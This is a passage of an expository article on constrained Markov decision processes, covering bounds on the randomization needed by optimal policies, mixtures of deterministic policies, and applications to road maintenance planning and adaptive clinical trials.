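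Now suppose the van passes through three villages, and a single constraint limits the driver to an average of at most 1.5 main streets per trip. One optimal policy is to take the main street always in the first village, half the time in the second and never in the third. It saves 1.5 minutes and has one extra action, in line with the theorem. Taking the main street half the time in every village also saves 1.5 minutes, so it is optimal too, but it has three extra actions even though only one constraint is active. The theorem guarantees that some optimal policy is sparse, but other optimal policies may randomize in more states than necessary.

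The step in the proof that sets variables to zero turns the second policy into the first. It raises the probability of the main street in the first village and lowers it in the third at the same rate, which keeps the average number of main streets at 1.5 and leaves the saving unchanged. The process stops when the probability reaches 1 in the first village and 0 in the third.

The policy a solver returns depends on its method. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it ends at a sparse policy. Interior-point methods, the main alternative, tend to stop in the middle of the set of optimal solutions, and getting a sparse policy then takes an extra step to move to a corner.

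These ties arise because all three main streets save the same time. If they save 3, 2 and 1 minutes, the only optimal policy is to always take the first, take the second with probability 1/2, and never take the third, which saves 4 minutes on average. A unique optimum must be sparse, since at least one optimum always is. The driver uses the limit on the streets that save the most time, and randomizes in the village where too little of it is left to take the main street every time.

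A budget of 2 main streets instead of 1.5 runs out exactly after the second village, and the best policy is deterministic. So $K$ is only an upper bound on the number of extra actions, even when all the constraints are active. The example of the traveller who can run or take a taxi also stays below this bound, because both budgets run out but the policy has only one extra action.

These results depend on the constraints applying to averages. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares two kinds of constraint in problems where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a given range. When the constraint limits the average in a single state, mixing a rewarding action that violates it with a safe one can be strictly better than a deterministic choice, and two actions are enough. When the limit has to hold at every step against the worst possible transitions,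 randomizing gains nothing. Mixing in a safe action brings the average within the limit at the current step, but the violation reappears at the next step whenever the unsafe action is drawn, so every action the policy might take has to be safe by itself.

### Long-run averages

The first general bound of this kind was for a different objective, the average reward per step over an endless run. According to Kallenberg, research on constrained MDPs started from a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. Derman showed that state-wise randomized policies are sufficient for such averages under a condition called unichain. In 1989, Ross showed in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, under the same condition and with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy has at most $K$ extra actions, so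 randomizing in more than $K$ states is never necessary.

The linear program is almost the same. The variable $x(s,a)$ is now the long-run share of steps on which the process is in state $s$ and the decision-maker takes action $a$. The flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the shares must add up to 1. These conditions give $N+1$ rows, but the flow equations add up to $0=0$, so one is redundant. Adding the $K$ budget rows gives $N+K$ in total, as before.

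The unichain condition requires that, under every deterministic policy, the process ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting (a recurrent class). Without this condition, the bound can fail. The two-region problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues has two constraints, which require the agent to spend at least a third of its time in each region. The problem is not unichain because the agent can stay in either region forever.

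This agent has to randomize in both regions as well as at the base. If it always stayed in a region after reaching it, it would never return to the base. If it always left a region after one step, it would have to enter that region on at least a third of all steps. Each entry takes a step at the base, and the agent also needs steps at the base to enter the other region, so it would spend more than a third of its time at the base. That would leave less than a third for the other region.

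So the best state-wise randomized policy has three extra actions with only two constraints.

In other problems that are not unichain, no state-wise randomized policy is optimal. Suppose a worker starts in room A and can stay there or go through a one-way door to room B. Each step in B earns 1, but the worker may spend at most half of the time there on average. If the worker leaves A with some fixed positive probability at each step, however small, they are certain to leave eventually and then spend the rest of an endless run in B, which breaks the limit. If the probability is zero, they earn nothing. The best policy is to toss a coin at the first step and then stay in the chosen room forever, which earns an average of 0.5. This policy has to treat the first step in room A differently from later ones. (With discounting the difficulty disappears, because it then matters when the worker leaves,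 and a suitable fixed probability meets the limit exactly.)

In *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984), Hordijk and Kallenberg had already found that an optimal policy for the general case is in general both randomized and time-dependent, and gave an algorithm to compute one. For the general case without budgets, Kallenberg describes a linear program with a second set of variables and two rows for each state, so the simple count no longer works. Kallenberg gives an example in which a corner of this program uses two actions in one state, even without budgets.

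It can be hard to tell whether Ross's result applies to a given problem. Kallenberg notes that checking the unichain condition is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases.

### Infinitely many states

Many models have infinitely many states, such as a queue that can be of any length. The linear program then has infinitely many rows, so we can't subtract one action per state from the number of rows, because both quantities are infinite.

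In the geometry of the previous section, the corners of the set of occupancy measures belong to deterministic policies when there are no budgets. If a plane cuts through a solid, the new corners lie on the old edges, so each is a weighted average of two old corners. Cutting with $K$ planes can create new corners inside faces of up to $K$ dimensions, and each of these is a weighted average of at most $K+1$ old corners. This argument does not depend on the number of states, although in infinite dimensions it is harder to prove that the corners exist and have the right form.

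Borkar extended Ross's bound to countably many states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) proves, under conditions its abstract calls "extremely general", that some optimal policy for long-run average costs needs no more randomizations than there are constraints.

The standard reference for discounted problems with countably many states is *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996). It shows that if a feasible policy exists, then an optimal state-wise randomized policy exists with at most $K$ extra actions. The action sets may be infinite, but they must be compact (closed and bounded, for sets of numbers). The transition probabilities must also vary continuously with the action, and the rewards must be upper semicontinuous, so that they can jump up at a point but not down. The theorem for finite problems is a special case of this result,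 and Feinberg and Shwartz mention that several special cases were already known.

In some models with a continuum of states, randomization is unnecessary. Suppose the three-speed traveller sees the exact temperature before setting off, and the temperature has a continuous distribution and no effect on the trip. The traveller can go slow whenever the temperature is below its 60th percentile and fast otherwise. This rule is deterministic because the temperature is part of the state, but it gives the same averages as the 60/40 policy.

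The Feinberg–Piunovskiy theorem generalizes this. A model is atomless if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In such a model, under a condition on how quickly episodes end, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected totals that any policy can. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) proves this for more general state spaces. It also shows that, without the atomless assumption, randomizing among $d+1$ deterministic policies is enough to match $d$ expected totals.

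### Randomizing only for a limited time

A policy with only one extra action can still randomize infinitely many times, because the process may keep returning to the state where the policy randomizes. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore looked for optimal policies that are deterministic and don't depend on time from some step onward. Before that step, the policies may randomize and depend on time.

In the early phase, randomization adds at most $K$ actions in total, counting each combination of state and time separately. Dependence on time also adds at most $K$ actions. Denardo and colleagues describe the same class of policies for finite problems and add that, over the whole early phase, such a policy uses at most $K$ more state-action pairs than a deterministic policy would.

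As an example, consider a machine with a single state and a discount factor of $\tfrac12$. At each step the operator can run it, which earns 1 and uses 1 unit of energy, or leave it idle. Running it at every step uses a discounted total of $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$ units, and the budget is 1.2. One optimal policy is to run the machine with probability 0.6 at every step, which requires a new random draw each time for as long as the process lasts. Another is to run it at the first step, run it with probability 0.4 at the second, and then leave it idle forever. The expected discounted energy use is

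$$1+\tfrac12\times 0.4=1.2,$$

so this policy also uses up the budget and earns the same expected reward. It needs only one random draw per episode.

Feinberg and Shwartz preferred policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomization in every run, which they call a "pleasing aesthetic property". A state-wise randomized policy may need infinitely many random draws. Both kinds of policy are optimal, so they earn the same reward, but the limited kind requires the decision-maker to keep track of time.

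*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* had introduced these policies a year earlier. It combines rewards with different discount factors, and it notes that the result was new even for a single discount factor. The 1996 paper includes an algorithm for computing the policies, which Iyer and Hemachandra improved in *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010).

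### Randomizing without a budget

An optimal policy can also need randomness in a problem with no budget, if the objective is not an expected total. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, Yu and Glynn, 2023) studies one such objective. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average of the highest $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. At level 0.5, it is the average of the better half. Maximizing the CVaR of rewards suits a risk-seeking decision-maker, who cares only about good outcomes.

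Suppose that in each period a decision-maker chooses between a sure payment of 6 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The aim is to maximize the average of the better half of all payments. Always taking the sure payment gives 6. Always gambling also gives 6, because wins make up only 30% of the periods and the better half has to include some zeros. But if the decision-maker gambles with probability $\tfrac57$, exactly half of the periods pay nothing. The better half then consists of the wins, which are about 21% of all periods, and the sure payments, which are about 29%. Its average is

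$$\frac{\tfrac{3}{14}\times 10+\tfrac{2}{7}\times 6}{\tfrac12}\approx 7.7.$$

Xia and colleagues prove that one extra action is enough to maximize long-run CVaR, assuming that the unichain condition holds and the process does not settle into a fixed cycle. Their proof also counts rows. It fixes the threshold above which outcomes belong to the top share and adds two rows to the linear program. The first requires rewards at or below the threshold to make up at least a share $\alpha$ of all steps, and the second requires rewards strictly below it to make up less than $\alpha$. Because the second inequality is strict, its slack variable is always positive and is one of the $N+2$ positive variables that the rows allow. This leaves at most $N+1$ for actions, so at most one action is extra, just as with a single active constraint.

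Minimizing CVaR, which a cautious decision-maker would do for losses, requires no randomness. The reason is in a formula for CVaR that Xia and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_y\Big\{\,y+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-y,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For any fixed $y$, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected value, and some deterministic policy minimizes it. To get a low CVaR, a decision-maker can choose the best $y$ and then a deterministic policy for it. To get a high CVaR, the decision-maker needs a single policy that keeps the expression high for every $y$, much as the traveller in the previous section needed a policy that did well against an opponent who set the prices after seeing it.

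## Choosing a policy once or randomizing at every visit

A state-wise randomized policy may draw actions many times in one episode, while a mixture draws one policy at the start. We can always replace either method with the other without changing the averages across episodes, but the replacement may need different probabilities or more memory, and single episodes can look very different under the two methods.

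### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists have long studied the same choice. They call a rule that prescribes one action after every possible history a "pure strategy". A deterministic policy is a pure strategy that depends only on the current state. A mixed strategy chooses a pure strategy at random once, before play begins. A behavioural strategy draws each action separately, with probabilities that can depend on the whole history.

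Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent in finite games with perfect recall, where players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Robert Aumann extended the theorem to infinite games in 1964. Equivalent strategies give every possible episode the same probability, which is a stronger condition than giving the same averages. The theorem applies to an MDP if the decision-maker can remember all past states and actions.

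To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, we ask at each point which pure strategies the decision-maker could still be following. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, give the formula. After a history $h$, the behavioural strategy takes action $a$ with probability

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the drawn strategy is consistent with } h \text{ and prescribes } a \text{ next})}{\Pr(\text{the drawn strategy is consistent with } h)}.$$

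Suppose a commuter tosses a fair coin at home to choose between taking a taxi from the platform and waiting for trains until one has room. On reaching the platform, the commuter could be following either strategy, so the formula gives the taxi a probability of $\tfrac12$. If the commuter is still there after a full train, they must be following the waiting strategy, so the probability of a taxi drops to zero. Under the equivalent behavioural strategy, the commuter therefore tosses the coin on arrival at the platform and remembers the result.

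Conversely, the decision-maker can do all the randomizing in advance. The commuter with the die could roll it many times at home and write down the results. This amounts to drawing a number $n$ with probability $(\tfrac23)^n\times\tfrac13$ and following the rule "wait for at most $n$ trains, then take a taxi". There are infinitely many such rules, and all except $n=0$ require the commuter to count trains.

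So the die is equivalent to a mixture of pure strategies with memory, but not to any mixture of deterministic policies, because a commuter who follows a deterministic policy never waits for a train and then takes a taxi. Denardo and colleagues point out that state-wise randomized policies in general can lack an equivalent mixture of deterministic policies. Such a mixture can always match a state-wise randomized policy's occupancy measure, but not always its probabilities for whole episodes.

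Computers have finite memory, and Main and Randour show that under this limit Kuhn's theorem holds in only one direction. A program that tosses a coin at every step, forever, needs no memory. An equivalent mixed strategy would have to choose from infinitely many sequences of actions, infinitely many of which have no repeating pattern that a finite program could store. A finite program that randomizes only at the start does have an equivalent that randomizes at every step. But the new program must track which strategies are still consistent with the history, and in some cases the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of strategies in the mix.

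### Converting probabilities into weights

If only the averages matter, we can replace a state-wise randomized policy with a mixture of deterministic policies, none of which needs memory. The simplest case is a policy $\pi$ that randomizes in a single state $s$. For each action $a$ that it uses there, consider the policy that always takes $a$ in $s$ and otherwise agrees with $\pi$. Let $n_a$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under this policy. According to the splitting formula of Denardo and colleagues, the mixture should follow it with probability

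$$w(a)=\frac{x(s,a)}{n_a},$$

where $x$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$.

No other weights could match $\pi$. Only one policy in the mixture takes $a$ in $s$, and it does so $n_a$ times per episode on average, so its weight times $n_a$ must equal $x(s,a)$.

We still have to check that the weights add up to 1. Let $f$ be the expected discount when the process first reaches $s$, which does not depend on what the decision-maker does there. Let $g_a$ be the expected discount between taking $a$ in $s$ and returning to $s$, counting it as zero if the process never returns. Then

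$$n_a=f\,(1+g_a+g_a^2+\dots)=\frac{f}{1-g_a}.$$

Under $\pi$, the expected number of visits is $f/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the average of the $g_a$ weighted by the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$. Multiplying by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives $x(s,a)$, so

$$w(a)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{1-g_a}{1-g}.$$

The average of $1-g_a$ is $1-g$, so the weights add up to 1. All the policies in the mixture act like $\pi$ in every state except $s$, and in $s$ the mixture takes each action as often as $\pi$ does. Dividing the mixture's occupancy measure by its state totals therefore gives $\pi$, so the mixture and $\pi$ have the same occupancy measure.

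The weight of an action is thus proportional to $\pi(a\mid s)/n_a$. If an action often returns the process to $s$, a policy that always takes it will take it many times per episode, so that policy should have a smaller weight in the mixture.

Suppose an episode starts in a state with two actions and the discount factor is 0.9. Action $a$ leaves the state for good, and action $b$ stays in it. Always taking $a$ gives 1 visit, and always taking $b$ gives $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ visits. A fair coin at each visit gives $1/(1-0.45)=\tfrac{20}{11}$ visits, half with each action. The weights are therefore

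$$w(a)=\frac{10/11}{1}=\frac{10}{11},\qquad w(b)=\frac{10/11}{10}=\frac1{11}.$$

The table compares this mixture with one that simply copies the probabilities of the coin:

| Policy | Uses of $a$ | Uses of $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin at each visit | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Always-$a$ with probability 10/11, always-$b$ with 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Always-$a$ or always-$b$, each with probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 |

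If each use of $b$ costs 1 and the budget is 1, tossing the coin at every visit is feasible, but choosing a policy once with the same probabilities uses five times the budget. To match that one-time choice by randomizing at every visit, the decision-maker would have to take $a$ with probability $0.5/5.5=\tfrac1{11}$.

The commuter with the die waits with probability $\tfrac23$ and takes a taxi with probability $\tfrac13$. Always waiting results in 2 platform visits on average and always taking a taxi results in 1, so the two deterministic policies each have weight $\tfrac12$. This commuter's average time and spending are therefore halfway between those of the two policies. The three-speed traveller can use the 60/40 split unchanged, because every policy visits the only state exactly once.

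### At most K + 1 policies

A policy can randomize in several states at once. Denardo and colleagues prove that if a policy has $m$ extra actions, some mixture of at most $m+1$ deterministic policies has the same occupancy measure. Some optimal policy has at most $K$ extra actions, so some optimal mixture uses at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. These can be chosen from a list of at most $K+1$ policies in which each policy differs from the next in exactly one state.

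Their algorithm finds the policies one at a time:

1. Start with any deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomized policy also uses.
2. Give this policy as much weight as possible. With weight $w$, a policy that visits state $s$ on average $n(s)$ times and takes $a$ there accounts for $w\,n(s)$ of the total $x(s,a)$. Increase $w$ until it accounts for all of $x(s,a)$ in some state that still has more than one action left.
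3. Subtract what the policy accounts for, and in that state switch to an action with some of its total left. This gives the next policy.
4. Repeat until every state has only one action left, and give the last policy the remaining weight.

The algorithm works because the flow equations are linear. Subtracting leaves a scaled-down occupancy measure of a policy with at least one fewer extra action, so the process ends after at most $m+1$ policies.

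Suppose the delivery van passes through two villages and may take the main street on at most 50% of trips in the first and 30% in the second. The best state-wise randomized policy takes the first main street with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. If the algorithm starts with the policy that takes both main streets, it can give that policy a weight of 0.3 before the second village's allowance runs out. The next policy takes only the first main street and gets a weight of 0.2, which uses up the rest of the first village's allowance. The last policy takes neither and gets the remaining 0.5. The algorithm therefore uses three policies for two constraints, and each policy differs from the next in one village.

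When two totals run out at the same time, the algorithm inserts a policy with weight zero so that consecutive policies still differ in only one state. Denardo and colleagues show that a zero weight can be unavoidable. In their example, the process starts in one of two states and stays there, and the policy tosses a fair coin at each step. Any list of three deterministic policies that matches this policy and changes one state at a time must give the middle one zero weight.

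The journal version, *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012), describes the algorithm as efficient and applies it to constrained problems. The decision-maker computes an optimal state-wise randomized policy and then splits it.

We can also get $K+1$ by counting the rows of a linear program that has one variable for each deterministic policy's weight in the mixture. The program has $K$ rows for the budgets and one row that makes the weights add up to 1, so a corner solution has at most $K+1$ positive weights. This argument is shorter, but it does not show that the policies differ in only one state at a time. The program is also usually very large, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

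Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, nevertheless use a method of this kind. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the decision-maker plays one of several independent processes at each step, and the others stay in their current states. Ten processes with ten states each have ten billion joint states, so listing a probability for each action in each joint state is impractical. A priority rule only needs a ranking of the hundred individual states, and plays the process whose current state ranks highest. With $K$ constraints, the decision-maker can act optimally by drawing one of $K+1$ priority rules at random at the start and following it throughout. The algorithm finds these rules by column generation, which keeps only a few rules in the linear program and adds a new one whenever it would improve the best mix so far. Each rule is optimal for an unconstrained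 problem that replaces the constraints with weighted penalties in the objective.

Some results with similar wording concern a different kind of randomization. In *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, González-Hernández and Villarreal (2009) show that, in atomless models, some optimal policy is a "convex combination" of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. They define this as a policy that draws again from those deterministic policies at every step. In their proof, the deterministic policies all have the same long-run distribution over states, so drawing once with the same probabilities, starting from that distribution, would give the same averages. In general, drawing once and drawing at every step can give different averages, as actions $a$ and $b$ show.

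### Equal averages, different episodes

In a problem with one state, a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 5, the decision-maker chooses at each step between a risky action that costs 1 and a safe action that costs nothing. Always taking the risky action has a discounted cost of 10. The decision-maker can toss a fair coin at each step to choose the action, or toss it once and take the same action forever. Both policies have an expected discounted cost of 5 and the same occupancy measure.

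With a coin toss at each step, the costs of different steps are independent and their variances add up. A fair coin contributes a variance of $\tfrac14$, which the discount multiplies by $0.9^{2t}$ at step $t$, so the total variance is

$$\frac14\,(1+0.81+0.81^2+\dots)=\frac{0.25}{0.19}\approx1.32.$$

With a toss at every visit, the total cost has a standard deviation of about 1.15. With a single toss, the total cost is either 0 or 10, and the standard deviation is 5. Both policies exceed the budget in half of all episodes, but the single toss exceeds it by 5 and the repeated toss usually by about 1. The single toss also requires more episodes to estimate the average cost because its total cost varies more.

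The difference grows with the discount factor $\gamma$. Tossing once gives a standard deviation $\sqrt{(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)}$ times as large as tossing at every visit. This ratio is about 4.4 for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 14 for $\gamma=0.99$.

These figures assume that later costs matter less. If the discount factor instead represents a 10% chance that the episode ends after each step, every use of the risky action incurs a cost of 1. The random length of the episode then raises the standard deviation of the total cost to 5 for the repeated toss and 8.4 for the single toss.

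With discounted costs, a rule that depends on the time step can avoid the spread. It takes the risky action whenever the action's discounted cost fits within the remaining budget, which happens on the first six steps, then on the twelfth, then on the seventy-second, and so on. Because the discount factor is above $\tfrac12$, later steps can always use up the remaining budget, so the total cost is exactly 5 in every episode. This rule has the same occupancy measure as the two randomized policies.

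A single draw does not always increase the spread. In the example with two villages, each main street saves a minute, and all the policies that match the state-wise optimum save 0.8 minutes on average. With independent draws in the two villages, the standard deviation of the saving is 0.68 minutes. With the mixture that the algorithm found, it is 0.87 minutes, because the van often takes both main streets or neither. But the algorithm can start from any policy that uses the right actions. If it starts from the policy that takes only the first main street, it finds a mixture in which the van takes only the first on 50% of trips, only the second on 30% and neither on 20%. The van then saves at most one minute per trip, and the standard deviation is 0.4 minutes.

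An agent that draws a policy once and follows it forever can satisfy a constraint only on average over many runs. The agent that has to monitor two regions could choose randomly between two deterministic policies at the start. With probability $\tfrac23$ it alternates between the base and the first region, and with probability $\tfrac13$ it goes to the second region and stays there. On average it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal, but in every run it completely neglects one region. If it tosses a coin at every step instead, its share of time in each place will approach one third in almost every run.

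### Payoffs that are not expected totals

The results so far rely on the occupancy measure, which determines any expected total with a single discount factor but not, for example, the probability of meeting a deadline. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove a more general result for payoffs that can depend on the whole episode. If each of $d$ payoffs has a finite expectation under every strategy, a mixture of at most $d+1$ pure strategies can match the expected payoffs of any strategy exactly. A mixture of at most $d$ pure strategies is enough to do at least as well on every payoff.

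The numbers come from Carathéodory's theorem. Any point in a $d$-dimensional convex hull is a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of the original points, just as any point in a triangle is a weighted average of its three corners. We can do at least as well with only $d$ strategies by improving all the payoffs together until we reach the boundary, where the relevant face has at most $d-1$ dimensions. A CMDP has $K+1$ payoffs, one for the reward and one for each cost, so $K+1$ strategies are again enough.

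Main and Randour illustrate the result with a commuter who can cycle or take a train during a strike, when long delays are likely. The commuter wants to reach work within 40 time units with a probability above 90% and take less than 27 time units on average. No pure strategy achieves both. Always taking the train is fast enough on average, but makes the commuter late too often. Trying the train twice and then cycling, which requires the commuter to remember how many times they have tried the train, is on time often enough but too slow on average. A suitable mixture of the two meets both requirements.

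Memory can be necessary even for discounted totals if the discount factors differ. In another of their examples, the discount factor is $\tfrac34$ for the first payoff and $\tfrac12$ for the second. The decision-maker can collect the second payoff for $r$ steps and then switch permanently to collecting the first. For $r=0,1,2,3$, this gives the payoff pairs $(5,0)$, $(4,1)$, $(3.25,1.5)$ and about $(2.69,1.75)$. Each value of $r$ gives a separate corner of the set of possible payoffs, so the set has infinitely many corners. Reaching a given corner requires counting exactly $r$ steps before switching, and randomizing cannot replace this counting.

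The same example shows why the general proof is harder than the one for ordinary CMDPs. As $r$ grows, the corners approach $(1,2)$, which is also a corner and results from never switching. The boundary becomes flat near this point, so $(1,2)$ maximizes a weighted sum of the payoffs only if the sum counts the second payoff alone. But $(0,2)$ has the same second payoff, so no choice of weights makes $(1,2)$ the unique best point. Main and Randour therefore rank the payoffs in order of priority, using a later one only to break ties in the earlier ones. They prove that for any randomized strategy, some pure strategy does at least as well under such a ranking.

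Finite expectations are necessary for an exact match. Suppose a player can collect 1 at each step or stop and go to a target. The two payoffs are the probability of reaching the target and the expected amount collected. A pure strategy that stops after $n$ steps gives $(1,n)$, and one that never stops gives $(0,\infty)$. If the player stops after $2^r$ steps with probability $1/2^{r+1}$, for $r=0,1,2,\dots$, they are certain to reach the target, and the expected amount is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\dots=\infty$. No mixture of finitely many pure strategies gives $(1,\infty)$, although with such a mixture the player can be certain to reach the target and collect any finite amount on average.

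Finite mixtures of pure strategies cannot reproduce the behaviour of every randomized strategy, even when they can match all the averages. In the one-state problem with a risky and a safe action, each pure strategy produces a single sequence of actions, so a mixture of 1,000 pure strategies can produce at most 1,000 sequences. Tossing a coin at every step can produce 1,024 different sequences in the first ten steps.

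## The case for using the randomized optimum

Every deterministic policy is also a randomized policy that gives one action probability 1 in each state, so the best randomized policy is at least as good as the best deterministic one in every CMDP. It is also easier to find, because known methods solve its linear program in polynomial time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. The randomized optimum can also be simple. In a finite discounted problem with $K$ constraints, it needs at most $K$ actions beyond the one per state that a deterministic policy uses.

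Randomizing also makes every bit of budget useful. For the commuter who can drive, take a taxi or wait for trains, each extra dollar of budget saves 2.5 minutes up to \$8, and 1 minute between \$8 and \$12. A deterministic commuter with a budget of \$7.99 has to wait for trains, which takes 50 minutes, but with one more cent they can drive, which takes 30. The randomized optimum averages about 30 minutes with either budget. This matters if the budget is roughly estimated or negotiated, because a small error in the budget then has only a small effect on travel time.

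### Probabilities as shares of a population

The 60/40 policy looks more sensible for a company that makes 1,000 trips a day than for a single traveller, who breaks either the time limit or the fuel limit on every trip. If 600 of the company's trips are slow and 400 are fast, total time is $600\times7+400\times2=5{,}000$ units, which is exactly the 5 units per trip that the budget allows. The company can check this total at the end of the day. It spends 2,600 units of money, compared with 7,000 if every trip goes at medium speed.

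This company doesn't need randomness. A dispatcher can mark 600 trips on the list as slow. If every driver rolled a die instead, the number of slow trips would vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 15. Each additional slow trip adds 5 units of time, so the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 77 units and would exceed the budget on almost half of all days. Fixing the number of slow trips gives the same expected totals without this variation.

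The dispatcher of a small fleet has to round the share of slow trips. Sixty percent of seven trips is 4.2, so the best the dispatcher can do is four slow trips and three fast ones. This costs 19 units of money instead of 18.2, still much less than the 49 units for going at medium speed every time.

In problems with several steps, we can read $x(s,a)$ as the average number of times a member of the population visits state $s$ and receives action $a$ there. Chance still affects how members move between states, but if they move independently, its effect on these averages shrinks as the population grows.

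This reading depends on the whole population sharing the budget. If each vehicle's tank holds 5 units of fuel, the fuel left over in the slow vehicles doesn't help the fast ones.

### Road maintenance

Highway agencies have planned maintenance this way for decades. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model that produces maintenance policies for each mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network. *20/30 Hindsight*, a 1996 article about the same system, explains that a Markov process describes how traffic and weather wear down the pavement and how much maintenance improves it. A linear program minimizes the total cost of keeping the network at specified standards.

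The solution can assign two or more treatments, each with its own probability, to roads in the same condition. With only one such road, the agency would have to choose the treatment at random, but across a network it can use each probability as the share of road miles that gets that treatment. If the policy is to resurface with probability 0.3 and 200 miles of road are in that condition, the agency resurfaces 60 miles.

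The system saved Arizona 14 million dollars in fiscal year 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and Golabi and colleagues forecast savings of another 101 million over the next four years. These figures cover the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much of the saving came from randomizing.

A percentage also doesn't determine which 60 miles to resurface. Alaska has a pavement system based on the same kind of model. Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni, in *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, describe technical committees that review the data and help set the boundaries of projects based on the system's recommendations. The committees include people from planning, design, materials, construction and maintenance. In a similar system for a national network of 45,000 kilometres, district offices use a separate program to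 relate the network-wide recommendations to individual road segments.

Leaving the choice to engineers has an advantage over drawing lots because they know things about particular roads that the model leaves out. But if they resurface the worst roads within each condition class, the roads that get each treatment are no longer typical of the class, and the model's forecasts for that treatment may be inaccurate.

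Road maintenance is therefore good evidence that agencies will use a randomized optimum when they can treat it as a plan for a population, but much weaker evidence that they would let chance decide what happens to a particular road.

### Clinical trials

Researchers want treatment assignment in clinical trials to be random because if nobody can predict which treatment the next patient will get, nobody can steer healthier patients towards one treatment, and the two groups remain comparable. But a conventional trial, which assigns treatments by a fair coin, gives about half of its patients the worse treatment. This is especially hard to justify for a rare disease, when the trial may include a large share of all patients with the disease.

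In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (2024), Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie look for a better compromise in trials with two treatments, where each patient's outcome is a success or a failure. The state is the number of successes and failures so far with each treatment, and the action is the next patient's treatment. The objective is the expected number of successes, starting from a uniform prior, under which all success rates are equally likely.

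The trial ends with a statistical test of whether the treatments differ. One constraint limits the type I error, the probability that the test finds a difference when there is none. Another sets a minimum power, the probability that the test finds a real difference. For a trial with 75 patients, Baas and colleagues limit the type I error to 5% and require a power of at least 60%. With 200 patients, the figures are 7% and 77%. Both constraints apply to averages over a prior, so the type I error can exceed its limit for particular success rates.

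This is not yet a standard CMDP, because the constraints and the objective use different assumptions about the treatments. The type I error constraint assumes that both treatments have the same success rate, while the objective treats the two rates as independent. To solve this, Baas and colleagues write the probability of reaching a state $x$ as a product,

$$\Pr(x)=g_\pi(x)\,q(x),$$

where $g_\pi(x)$ depends only on the policy and $q(x)$ only on the prior. Under a different prior, only the second factor changes, to some $q_c(x)$. Multiplying the cost in each state by $q_c(x)/q(x)$ therefore turns an expectation under the second prior into one under the first.

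Suppose each treatment has been tried on one patient and both treatments have succeeded. With independent uniform priors, $q(x)=\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. If both treatments have the same unknown success rate $\theta$, then $q_c(x)=\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta=\tfrac13$. Costs in this state therefore count $\tfrac43$ times as much in the type I error constraint.

After this change, the usual theorem on extra actions applies. Baas and colleagues remark that randomization, which trial designers usually want anyway, "arises naturally" in this way. But a trial with 75 patients has about 1.4 million states in which someone must choose a treatment, and with two constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most two of them, too few to make the assignments unpredictable. In their main experiments, Baas and colleagues therefore require every patient to have at least a 5% chance of getting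 each treatment.

They compare their designs with one that Williamson and colleagues published in 2017, which penalizes trials that give either treatment to fewer than 15% of patients. The table shows the expected number of successes under the uniform prior:

| Design | 75 patients | 200 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin for every patient | 37.5 | 100 |
| Limit on estimation error only | 41.3 | 113 |
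| Williamson and colleagues | 45.3 | 122 |
| Limits on estimation error, type I error and power | 45.4 | 123 |
| Limits on type I error and power only | 46.9 | 128 |

Estimation error here means the mean squared error in the estimated difference between the treatments. For the design in the second row, this error is within 5% of the error under fair-coin assignment when there are 75 patients, and within 10% when there are 200.

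Constraints can also protect against a bad prior. In one 200-patient example, the prior gives the new treatment an expected success rate of 60% and the old one 30%. Baas and colleagues also require the policy to achieve at least 99% of the best possible result under a uniform prior. This lowers the expected number of successes under the original prior only from 118 to 117.

Baas and colleagues came close to the randomized optimum without computing it exactly, which weakens the case for using the exact optimum. They searched for the best Lagrange multipliers and then raised them slightly until the resulting policy was feasible. In a 75-patient trial with limits on type I error and power, this policy came within 0.014% of the optimum, a difference of less than a hundredth of a success per trial. The problem has so many states that changing the action in one of them barely affects any average,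 so finding the exact probabilities gains little.

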